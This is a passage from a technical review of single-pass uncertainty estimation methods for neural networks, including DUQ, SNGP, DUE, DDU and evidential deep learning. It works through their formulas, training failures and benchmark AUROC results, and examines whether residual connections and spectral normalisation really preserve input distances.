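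Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ because, on CIFAR-10, the penalty improved OOD detection but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. For FashionMNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ by testing on a third dataset. For CIFAR-10, they measured how well the uncertainty separated right from wrong answers on familiar validation images. The second method needs no OOD data, but it tunes λ for abstention rather than OOD detection, and the best score for one task may not be the best for the other.

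The length scale σ was chosen by validation accuracy, but in a two-dimensional toy problem, a small σ was important for good uncertainty estimates and made no difference to accuracy. Changing σ after training does not change how inputs rank by uncertainty, because every class uses the same σ. The choice matters through its effect on training, so a user can't fix a bad one afterwards.

DUQ can also confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous input between two centroids can be as far from both as an unfamiliar one. DUQ can place the centroids of easily confused classes close together, which helps, but van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

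### DUQ's training failures

Several groups have had difficulty training DUQ on more than ten classes. Mukhoti and colleagues left it out of their CIFAR-100 comparison because its one-versus-all loss did not converge. With 100 classes, the loss for each image has one term that pulls it towards its class centroid and 99 that push it away from the others. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 with DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, possibly because of the gradient penalty. Training worked after the researchers replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation and carefully balanced the length scale, momentum and learning rate.

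Liu and colleagues instead kept the gradient penalty and replaced the kernel layer with a Gaussian process layer. This version reached 79.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, close to the ordinary network's 80.4%. The kernel layer and the gradient penalty each worked without the other, so combining them may cause the problem. However, the networks and settings also differed, so there may be other explanations.

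The repaired DUQ was still unstable. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification*, its AUROC with SVHN as the OOD set was 0.887 ± 0.063, compared with 0.896 ± 0.016 for DDU. The averages are close, but DUQ's spread is about four times as wide, so the result of training a single network is much less predictable. DUQ is also slow to train. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, an epoch took 103 seconds, compared with 21 for a softmax network, so training took about as long as it would for an ensemble of five softmax networks.

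### Gaussian process heads

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here the function maps features to logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into class probabilities. A kernel, such as k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)) with length scale ℓ, sets how strongly the function's values at two points are related. Training reduces the variance of these values near the training data, but far from the data the variance returns to its starting level. Exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so SNGP and DUE each approximate it.

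SNGP passes the features through a layer of D random cosines,

φ(x) = √(2s²/D) cos(Wz + b),

where W and b are random and stay fixed, and s² is the kernel's amplitude. The logits are g_c(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ_c, and training adjusts the weights β_c together with the feature extractor. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 cosines. In the last epoch, SNGP also computes a covariance matrix for these weights by the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around their trained values. For two classes, it is

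V = (κI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ)⁻¹,

where p_i is the predicted probability for training example i, and κ is the inverse of the prior variance. (Liu and colleagues use τ for the prior variance in some formulas and for its inverse in this one, which matters to anyone implementing the method with a value other than 1.) At test time, the variance is v(x) = φ(x)ᵀVφ(x), and SNGP shrinks the logits before the softmax:

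p(y | x) = softmax(g(x) / √(1 + (π/8)v(x))).

For example, logits of 4 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.98 if the variance is 0, 0.79 if it is 20, and 0.65 if it is 100. As the variance grows, the output approaches an even split. The final score is usually the entropy or the largest probability, so it reflects both unfamiliarity and ambiguity.

The weight p_i(1 − p_i) makes the variance depend on how closely the network fits its training data. A training example with a predicted probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.09, but one with 0.999 has a weight of 0.001. A network trained until it is nearly certain of every label could therefore show high variance even in familiar regions. The multi-class version in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) avoids this effect by leaving out these weights.

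The random cosines introduce another weakness, because a finite set of them gives a linear model, in which distant examples can still reduce the variance. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained SNGP on a toy problem with a gap in the data. The uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points but almost vanished with a million. Suppose κ is 1 and each example adds 0.001 to the precision in some unfamiliar direction. The variance there is 0.5 after 1,000 examples and 0.001 after a million. It may still be higher than in familiar regions, but it is too small to affect the logits, so it no longer shows up in the entropy.

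According to *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024), SNGP has five additional settings: the bound used in spectral normalisation, the number of iterations for estimating each layer's largest stretch, the number of cosines, the length scale and the prior.

DUE replaces the cosines with inducing points, a small set of artificial points in feature space that stand in for the training set. Before training, it finds their starting positions by clustering the features of 1,000 training images. Training then adjusts the points, the kernel and the feature extractor together. Let Z be the inducing points, K_ZZ the kernel values between them, k_Z those between the input and each point, and S the learned covariance of the function's values at the points. The variance at a new input is

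v(x) = k(z, z) − k_Zᵀ K_ZZ⁻¹ (K_ZZ − S) K_ZZ⁻¹ k_Z.

If the one-feature example has inducing points at 0 and 4, ℓ = 1, and function values known exactly at those points (S = 0), the variance is about 0.01 at 0.1 and almost 1, its starting level, at 10. Unlike SNGP's variance, it stays high far from the inducing points no matter how many training examples there are. For classification, DUE draws 32 sets of logits from the Gaussian process, averages their softmax outputs and takes the entropy of the average. All 32 draws use the same features, so the network runs only once.

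However, DUE's training objective encourages collapse. For an exact Gaussian process in regression, the objective includes the penalty ½ log |K + ηI|, where K holds the kernel values between training points and η is the noise variance. With two training points and η = 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 if their features are far apart and −0.78 if they are identical. Bringing features together therefore improves the objective, and van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that the same holds with enough inducing points. They counter collapse with residual connections and spectral normalisation, setting the normalisation bound as tight as they can without noticeably harming accuracy.

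On CIFAR-10, raising the number of inducing points in DUE from ten to 1,000 made no significant difference to accuracy or log-likelihood, though the experiment did not test OOD detection. With SVHN as the OOD set, DUE's AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.940 for both DUQ and SNGP and 0.967 for an ensemble of five.

DUE also works for regression, which DUQ's loss does not allow. On a benchmark that predicts how individual infants respond to a treatment, DUE had an error of 0.48 when the most uncertain 10% of cases were handed to an expert, and 0.91 when the cases were chosen at random. An ensemble had errors of 0.76 and 1.14.

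### The case for DDU

The strongest evidence for these methods is DDU's performance on CIFAR. Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of familiar and OOD datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The ensembles have five members.

| Method | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
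|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.9444 | 0.8939 | 0.8842 | 0.7742 | 0.8153 |
| DUQ | 0.9371 | 0.8592 | 0.8683 | no convergence | no convergence |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.9113 | 0.8997 | 0.8571 | 0.7885 |
| DDU | 0.9786 | 0.9134 | 0.9107 | 0.8753 | 0.8313 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.9773 | 0.9213 | 0.9006 | 0.7954 | 0.8295 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.9718 | 0.9133 | 0.9090 | 0.7700 | 0.8282 |

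DDU beats the other single-pass methods in every column and both ensemble scores in four of the five. Three of those four leads are smaller than 0.002, so it is fair to say that DDU matches an ensemble with about a fifth of the compute and has a large advantage only on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. DUQ does worse than plain softmax entropy wherever it trains, which is hard to reconcile with the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg that places DUQ with DDU and DUE in the top tier for OOD detection.

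SNGP's AUROC against SVHN is less certain than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues used the same architecture and datasets and reported 0.960 over ten seeds, with the largest softmax probability as the score. With a score based on the sum of the exponentiated logits, their AUROC rose to 0.984, higher than DDU's 0.9786. Mukhoti and colleagues used the entropy of averaged softmax samples, and their SNGP results also varied much more between runs (± 0.013, against ± 0.002 for DDU). The choice of score and training recipe can therefore reverse the ranking of SNGP and DDU. Training both with the same recipe and trying more than one score for SNGP would give a user a better basis for choosing between them.

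DDU is also limited in practice because, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, both it and DUQ require changes to the model. Anyone can fit Gaussians to the features of an already trained network, but if the network was trained without spectral normalisation, the CIFAR results are weak evidence for how well the density will work.

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU for choosing which data to label. In one experiment, the pool held 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Selecting by softmax entropy never raised accuracy much above 50%, while selecting by DDU reached 70% with 240 labels. This is consistent with softmax entropy repeatedly selecting ambiguous digits, whose labels add little to training.

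On CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues found that DDU clearly beat the softmax baseline at this task and was competitive with an ensemble. However, their softmax baseline used a separate network without DDU's modifications. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, softmax entropy did better than density when both used DDU's network. Some of DDU's advantage over Mukhoti and colleagues' baseline may therefore have come from the modified network rather than from the density.

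## Choosing an evidential output, and what its loss determines

An evidential network represents both its prediction and its uncertainty in one output. For classification, this output is a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities, rather than the single set an ordinary classifier gives. For K classes, the Dirichlet has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K. Their sum S is the total concentration, and the predicted probability of class k is α_k / S. As S grows, the distribution clusters more tightly around the prediction.

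Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced the method that gave the family its name. They replaced the softmax with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative. Each output e_k is the evidence for class k, and α_k = e_k + 1. The belief in class k is e_k / S, and the remainder is the vacuity,

u = K / S.

With no evidence, the vacuity is 1. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, S is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2. The scheme comes from subjective logic, an extension of probability theory. As *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) explains, subjective logic obtains ordinary probabilities by sharing the vacuity among the classes. Here each class gets 0.02, so the class with the evidence has a probability of 0.82, or 41/50.

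Sensoy and colleagues illustrated the benefit by rotating a handwritten 1. A softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply beyond about 50 degrees.

### Two outputs with the same prediction

Suppose a two-class network could output Dirichlet parameters of either (9, 1) or (90, 10) for an input. Both predict class probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), but the vacuity is 0.2 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The mutual information, another common summary of a Dirichlet, is 0.042 nats for the first and 0.005 for the second. An operator who rejects every input with a vacuity above 0.1 would reject the input if the network gave the first output and accept it if the network gave the second.

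A single observed label cannot be used to tell which output is right, because both outputs give it the same marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the label averaged over the Dirichlet, which is α_y / S for label y. Under both outputs, it is 0.9 for the first class and 0.1 for the second. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, that the best Dirichlet is not unique if training uses only this likelihood. They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the starting weights, and the parameters varied widely between runs. Adding a regulariser greatly reduced the variation.

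Sensoy and colleagues considered two other losses, which average the error over the Dirichlet instead of averaging the probabilities first. One uses the log loss and the other the squared error. The squared-error version is

Σ_k [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1)],

where p_k is the predicted probability, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The second term is the variance of the Dirichlet. For any given prediction, it shrinks as S grows, whether or not the prediction is correct.

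To counter this, the loss includes a regulariser that penalises evidence for the wrong classes. It resets the true class's Dirichlet parameter to 1 and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the resulting distribution to a uniform Dirichlet, whose parameters are all 1. The regulariser's weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs.

The table gives the average loss for the two outputs when 90% of the labels for such inputs are the first class, exactly as predicted.

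| Training loss | (9, 1) | (90, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood (minus its logarithm) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Expected log loss | 0.383 | 0.330 |
| Expected squared error | 0.196 | 0.182 |
| Expected squared error plus regulariser, λ = 1 | 0.327 | 1.795 |

The labels and the prediction are the same in every row, but the first loss is the same for both outputs, the next two are lower for (90, 10), and the last is lower for (9, 1). With the squared error, which output has the lower loss changes at a λ of about 0.01. The training recipe therefore determines whether the network's vacuity is closer to 0.2 or to 0.02.

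Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because the other losses produced excessive belief and were less stable in their experiments. Later papers do not always use this loss. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), for example, uses "evidential deep learning" to mean the log-loss version, so results published under the same name may come from different losses.

### Evidence from feature density

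Nothing in the losses above limits the evidence for inputs unlike the training data. PostNet (2020) and NatPN (2022) try to solve this by deriving evidence from the density of the training features. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, set out both methods. PostNet gives each class a normalising flow, a trainable density model that reshapes a simple distribution to fit the data. Its parameters are

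α_c(x) = 1 + N_c q(z | c),

where N_c is the number of training examples in class c, and q(z | c) is the density at the input's features z. If two classes have 500 examples each, densities of 0.178 and 0.018 give (90, 10), while densities of 0.016 and 0 give (9, 1). Far from the training features, both densities approach 0 and the output approaches (1, 1), with a vacuity of 1.

NatPN uses one flow for all classes and a separate classifier for the class probabilities χ(x):

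α(x) = n₀χ₀ + n(x)χ(x).

Here n(x) is proportional to the density at z, χ₀ is a default prediction, usually uniform, and n₀ is the number of observations the default counts as. Both methods minimize the expected log loss minus λ times the entropy of the Dirichlet, so a larger λ gives a more spread-out distribution.

The amount of evidence depends on the scale of the features. Shen and colleagues gave PostNet six features on CIFAR-10. Doubling the values of all six would divide every density by 64 and turn (90, 10) into (2.4, 1.1), raising the vacuity from 0.02 to 0.57. When the extractor trains together with the flow, it can rescale the features to produce whatever amount of evidence minimises the loss. Batch normalisation, which PostNet requires, limits the overall scale, but the features can still form tight clusters of very high density.

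### The theoretical objection

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) asks whether any such loss can train a network to quantify its epistemic uncertainty. It requires the expected uncertainty to fall as the sample grows and, with unlimited data, the distribution to shrink to a single point at the true class probabilities.

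They studied repeated tosses of one coin, a problem with no input features. Their first theorem covers losses without a regulariser. If the underlying loss is convex, as the log loss and the squared error are, the best output puts all its weight on a single point. This holds after ten tosses or ten thousand, so the output never reflects any uncertainty about the coin.

Two further theorems state that a regulariser fails the second requirement if λ is too large and the first if λ is too small. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which set the differential entropy of a single point to 0 when it is −∞. The theorem about small λ does not survive the correction. However, Shen and colleagues prove a stronger version of the other one. For the expected log loss with a uniform Dirichlet as the prior, the best parameters are

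α(x) = 1 + p(x) / λ,

where p(x) is the vector of true class probabilities. With probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), a λ of 0.1 gives (10, 2) and a vacuity of 0.17, while a λ of 0.01 gives (91, 11) and a vacuity of 0.02. In general, the vacuity is K / (K + 1/λ). It is the same for all familiar inputs, and it does not depend on the number of training examples, so it cannot measure epistemic uncertainty.

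The formula assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum. It also doesn't apply exactly to the original method, because Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler regulariser that penalises evidence for every class. But in the original loss too, each example's contribution depends only on its label, the output and λ, so the best output for an input does not depend on how many similar examples there are.

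Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels. Each label is sampled from the class probabilities for its input, so a network can learn those probabilities from labels. But no dataset contains samples from a distribution over class probabilities, because the true probabilities for a given input are fixed.

In the paper's own simulation of a fair coin with λ = 1, uncertainty did fall with more data. The entropy of the best distribution dropped from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. These figures fit a calculation that weighs a single penalty against the summed loss of all the tosses, as in ordinary Bayesian inference. For N tosses, that calculation gives a standard deviation of about √(λ/2N) and, at N = 100, an entropy of 8.19 bits, which matches the paper's table. Evidential training adds a penalty for every example, so N cancels out, and the entropy would stay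 close to its maximum of 9.97 bits however many tosses there were. The simulation is therefore poor evidence about how evidential networks respond to more data.

Bengs and colleagues mention that λ could decrease as N grows, but object that someone outside the network would then control its uncertainty. Setting λ to 1/N gives α(x) = 1 + N p(x), as if all N training examples were copies of x. The vacuity would shrink at the same rate for an input with thousands of similar examples as for one with only a few.

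### Empirical tests

Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential outputs with a reference distribution, the predictions that ordinary networks make for an input when each is trained on a fresh dataset of the same size. They used a two-class problem with one input feature x and a true probability of 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the test inputs between 0 and 1. They estimated the reference for training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples by training 100 networks on resampled data.

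Without a regulariser, the networks that averaged the loss over the distribution predicted one concentrated almost at a single point, and their parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs. A regulariser widened the distribution, but it still differed substantially from the reference at all three dataset sizes, especially where there were no training data. This pattern changed little across six values of λ between 0 and 0.5. The comparison requires the spread to be right at each size, which is stricter than requiring it to shrink as the data grow.

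The reference depends on the architecture, loss and optimiser of the retrained networks, so Jürgens and colleagues do not treat it as the true epistemic uncertainty. Their theorem about regularised losses proves only that the output differs from the reference for some λ and some input, so it doesn't rule out a well-chosen λ for a particular problem. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jiménez and colleagues used a similar reference in 2026 and found that methods that output a distribution over predictions captured only part of the variance between retrained models and none of their bias.

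Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on image datasets of increasing size and measured the average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose with more data, but the mutual information stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate also changed with λ, although the label noise was the same.

They then lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, and smaller values always gave better OOD detection. At 0.0001, the formula gives a vacuity of 0.001 for every familiar image. Shen and colleagues therefore interpret these networks as OOD detectors that learn to produce a large total concentration on familiar inputs. As evidence, they replaced the usual objective with a squared error that pulls the logarithms of the parameters towards fixed targets, and found that the networks detected OOD images about as well as before.

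### Which objections apply to PostNet and NatPN

Computing evidence from a density removes some of these problems but not the dependence on λ.

| Objection | Direct evidence outputs | PostNet and NatPN |
|---|---|---|
| Many Dirichlets fit equally well | Yes, with the marginal likelihood and no regulariser | No, because they use a different loss |
| Without a regulariser, evidence grows without limit | Yes, with the expected log loss or squared error | Yes, if the extractor can concentrate the features |
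| λ rather than the amount of data sets the uncertainty on familiar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the extractor and flow can reach the optimum |
| Evidence is unconstrained far from the training data | Yes, unless training includes OOD examples | No, but feature collapse can hide unfamiliar inputs |

PostNet's evidence need not grow with the data, even though its formula contains the class size N_c. If the number of examples doubles, the extractor and flow can halve the density and produce the same Dirichlet. Freezing the extractor would make this harder, because a density over fixed features must integrate to 1, so the flow cannot halve it everywhere.

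The benefit far from the training data is also hard to find in practice. Belief Matching, a method with direct evidence outputs, trains with essentially the same loss as PostNet, so comparing the two on the same backbone nearly isolates the effect of the density head. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues found that Belief Matching had the higher AUROC on all four OOD sets, including 0.975 against 0.944 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, PostNet led only on SVHN, with 0.759 against 0.715, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of the Belief Matching result (0.096 over five runs). They also trained a PostNet with two features so that they could plot its feature space. The density was low away from the training data, as intended, but the extractor had mapped the OOD images to the same region as familiar ones.

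NatPN's OOD detection result depended on how its Dirichlet output was summarised. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD set, the same trained networks had an AUROC of 0.178 using mutual information and 0.670 using differential entropy. Anyone using NatPN should test more than one summary before attributing poor detection to the architecture or the density.

Another way to limit evidence on unfamiliar inputs is to include OOD examples in training. Prior networks learn to output a flat Dirichlet for these examples, but training this way made them sensitive to architecture. Published results for prior networks conflict, which Shen and colleagues attribute to batch normalisation. Removing batch normalisation from VGG-16 and ResNet backbones improved OOD detection.

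### Replies and repairs

The best defence of evidential networks is that many tasks need only a ranking of inputs. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that OOD detection requires unfamiliar inputs to score higher than familiar ones, but does not require the scores to have an absolute meaning. An evidential network can therefore detect OOD inputs well even if its vacuity does not fall with more data. This defence does not apply to a fixed threshold such as "reject above 0.1", because changing λ changes what 0.1 means.

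*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) found that NatPN's prior settings had relatively little effect on its performance. This supports the defence for ranking tasks, but it does not test whether the uncertainty shrinks as data grow. Poor OOD detection does not test this either. Hofman and colleagues present the poor OOD detection of evidential networks on ImageNet as further evidence for the theoretical criticism, but Shen and colleagues observed good OOD detection on CIFAR-10 from the kind of network whose uncertainty stayed constant.

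Shen and colleagues propose fixing this by giving the network a meaningful target. They draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data, and train an ordinary network on each. They then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of these networks' predictions, a process called distillation. The evidential network's uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.896 with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, compared with 0.874 for Belief Matching, but it was no better with SVHN as the OOD set. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where even an older method that distils an ordinary ensemble reached 0.766 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.748 for the best method without distillation.

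The repaired network still needs only one pass at test time, but it requires training the other 100 networks first. The distilled uncertainty also depends on the size of the subsets. For a simple average, estimates from 80% subsets of one dataset vary only half as much as estimates from fresh full-size datasets, so the distilled uncertainty could be too low even if the network reproduces its target perfectly.

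Other repairs change the loss or the form of the output. Fisher-EDL adjusts the squared error using the Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation reveals about a distribution's parameters. Shen and colleagues' formula does not cover Fisher-EDL, but the method did not stand out in their tests. Gillis and Trappenberg list a 2025 variant by Yoon and Kim that replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution. Greater flexibility alone would not avoid the limitation in Bengs and colleagues' first theorem, which holds for any distribution over class probabilities. A variant would also need a loss or training target that reflects how much data the network has seen.

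## Choosing the architecture

SNGP, DUE and DDU all combine residual connections with spectral normalisation to make it harder for training to discard information that the uncertainty head needs. The mathematical argument for this combination does not hold for most networks that people use. In experiments, the residual connections seem to matter more than the normalisation.

### How a residual block keeps inputs apart

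A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g is a short stack of layers. Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor of a, so ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ a‖x − y‖ for any two inputs. The difference between the block's outputs is

f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)).

The second part has a length of at most a‖x − y‖. At worst it points in the opposite direction to the first part and cancels that much of it, and at most it adds the same amount. For a below 1, therefore,

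(1 − a)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖x − y‖.

A function is bi-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs, divided by the distance between their inputs, has a lower bound above zero and a finite upper bound. The lower bound rules out complete feature collapse, because two different inputs can't receive identical features. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features.

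The network that sorts tomatoes by colour shows what the shortcut does. If each object is described by its colour and texture, a ripe tomato might be (1, 0) and a red rubber ball (1, 1). If g depends only on colour, it might map both to (0.5, 0). A plain layer that outputs g alone would make the two objects identical, but a residual block adds the input to g and outputs (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), which are as far apart as the inputs. Training could still produce a g that counteracts the shortcut, for instance by subtracting 0.9 times the texture, which would leave the outputs 0.1 apart.

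Plain layers have no such protection. A ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it maps −1 and −5 to the same value. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) suggests using a "leaky" ReLU in plain layers, which instead multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. This keeps −1 and −5 distinct, but ten such activations could shrink a distance by a factor of 10²⁰.

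Valentin also derives the bounds for a whole network, which are the bounds for one block raised to the power of the number of blocks. For ten blocks they are:

| Largest stretch of g (a) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |

With a = 0.9, two inputs that start 1 apart could end up anywhere between 10⁻¹⁰ and 613 apart. This guarantee is nearly useless, since no density head could use a difference of 10⁻¹⁰. With a = 0.1 the guarantee is meaningful, but each block can change its input only slightly, which limits what the network can learn. These bounds describe the worst cases, in which every block shrinks or stretches the same difference as much as it can, so a trained network may preserve distances far better.

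### Why practical networks lack the guarantee

The bounds assume that a block outputs as many numbers as it receives. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that a function that reduces the number of dimensions cannot be bi-Lipschitz. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image into 640 features, so it must give some different images identical features, whatever its weights.

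Near a given image, at most 640 independent directions of change affect the features, and at least 2,432 leave them almost unchanged. Many small steps along such directions could lead to a distant image with nearly the same features. The theorem does not imply that this distant image would look like a photograph, so natural images that are far apart could still have different features.

(The appendix of the same paper gives the lower bound for a residual block as 1/(1 + a), which is a mistake. If g(x) = −0.9x, the block multiplies every distance by 0.1, whereas 1/(1 + a) is 0.53. The paper's own main proof uses the correct 1 − a.)

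Convolutional networks reduce dimensions through pooling and strides. A convolution with a stride of 2 is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by dropping every second pixel. Dropping every second value from a row of alternating 0s and 1s that starts with 0, 1 can leave only zeros, which makes the row indistinguishable from a blank one. Blurring the row first avoids this confusion, but it turns the stripes into a constant 0.5, which is indistinguishable from uniform grey.

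Batch normalisation can break the bounds even where the dimensions stay the same. It divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the scale is 1, it stretches distances tenfold and raises a limit of 0.9 to 9. In the experiments of Postels and colleagues, only DUE's spectral normalisation covered the batch normalisation layers. The other methods restricted only the convolutional and fully connected layers.

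Spectral normalisation relies on an estimate of a weight matrix's spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any direction. Power iteration produces this estimate by starting from a guess at the most stretched direction and improving it step by step. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1. A guess halfway between them gives an estimate of 1.58, and one iteration raises it to 1.96. The estimate never exceeds the true value, so a layer rescaled by it can still stretch distances beyond the intended limit. SNGP does one iteration per batch, according to *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*. Postels and colleagues note that calculating the norm exactly for convolutions would take too much computation.

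Most users deliberately set the limit above 1, which is the biggest departure from the theory. Smith and colleagues report that earlier work typically used values between 3 and 6, and Hofman and colleagues still used 6 for SNGP in 2026. At a limit of 6, the lower bound's factor, 1 − a, is −5, which rules nothing out because distances are never negative. Any limit of 1 or more allows g(x) = −x, which makes the block map every input to zero. The limit also applies to each weight layer separately, so with a limit of 6, a block with two such layers could stretch distances by a factor of 36.

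In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless describe spectral normalisation as making the features approximately distance-preserving. That may be true of a particular trained network, but these settings don't ensure it.

### What can survive downsampling

Smith and colleagues offer a weaker explanation of why the recipe might still work. Downsampling removes fine patterns but can leave coarse ones intact. For example, a network that halves the resolution twice loses patterns that repeat more than once every eight pixels. If residual blocks preserve coarse differences between images, those differences can reach the features.

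They prove that a residual block scales coarse differences by a factor of at least 1 − a if the stack g shrinks distances and the difference between the two inputs to each ReLU is concentrated in coarse patterns. They checked the second condition on FashionMNIST with a limit of 0.9. It held for 86% of image pairs at the input, but for only 18% after the first block.

The theorem's conclusion held much more often than its conditions did. With limits below 1, g shrank the coarse differences for every pair tested on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. With a limit of 6, it shrank them for only 55% of pairs in the first block on MNIST, although the figure varied widely between seeds. On CIFAR-10, it shrank them for every pair at every limit, and also without spectral normalisation. The theory may explain why these residual networks keep images apart, but on CIFAR-10 it is not a reason to add the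 normalisation.

They also searched for collapse by changing CIFAR-10 images step by step while keeping the features as constant as possible. After the images had moved 4.47 in pixel distance, the features had moved 0.89 with a limit of 0.9 and 0.71 with a limit of 6. When the search used only coarse changes, the features moved even less, by 0.63 and 0.50, although the theory had implied that coarse changes would be harder to make without moving the features. Blurring the feature maps after every block prevented coarse collapse but greatly reduced accuracy.

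### Pixel distance may be the wrong distance

Even a perfect guarantee would preserve only the distance between images' pixel values. In a 32 × 32 greyscale image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes all 1,024 pixels from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, a distance of √1024 = 32. Pasting an unfamiliar object into a 4 × 4 patch changes at most 16 pixels, a distance of at most 4. A network that preserved these distances would therefore treat the shifted stripes as much more unusual than the image with the new object.

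Postels and colleagues suggest this is why distance-preserving constraints have so little effect in their experiments. Distances may be more informative for tables of measurements, where each column has a fixed meaning. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods on 13 tabular regression datasets. They generated the targets, so they could calculate the true uncertainty given the training sample. SNGP was one of the two methods whose estimates came closest to it. This fits the idea that distance awareness helps on such data, but SNGP's Gaussian process head could also explain the result.

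### Residual and plain networks on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues is the clearest example of one score depending on architecture while others hardly change. The table shows the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-O images. The energy score is based on the sum of the exponentiated logits, and the ensembles have three members.

| Network | Accuracy | Softmax entropy | Energy score | DDU density | Ensemble, mutual information |
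|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 76.8% | 0.527 | 0.571 | 0.731 | 0.648 |
| VGG-16 | 72.5% | 0.507 | 0.520 | 0.543 | 0.606 |

The density score varies by 0.188 across the three networks, compared with 0.051 or less for each of the other scores. Softmax entropy was close to chance on all three, so it could not fall much, but the ensemble's score could have fallen further and dropped by only 0.042. The density score's variation would have been hard to predict from accuracy, because the VGG-16 was only 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet-50.

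The VGG-16 lacks residual connections and spectral normalisation, and it also differs from the ResNets in depth and layer sizes. Mukhoti and colleagues see the result as support for regularising the features, but they acknowledge that residual connections alone could be contributing to the ResNets' good results.

DDU beat the other single-pass methods on CIFAR with all four networks tested: Wide-ResNet-28-10, ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121. All four have some kind of shortcut connection, so the ranking of methods may be fairly stable within this group but may not hold for a network without shortcuts.

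### Whether stronger constraints help

If distance preservation explained the good results, tightening the limit should improve them. Smith and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits and reported the AUROC for two OOD sets, mainly to show that their networks were competitive. Only the normalisation changes, so the figures are also a useful test.

| Limit | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 as OOD | SVHN as OOD |
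|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 0.869 | 0.935 |
| 0.95 | 94.6% | 0.868 | 0.917 |
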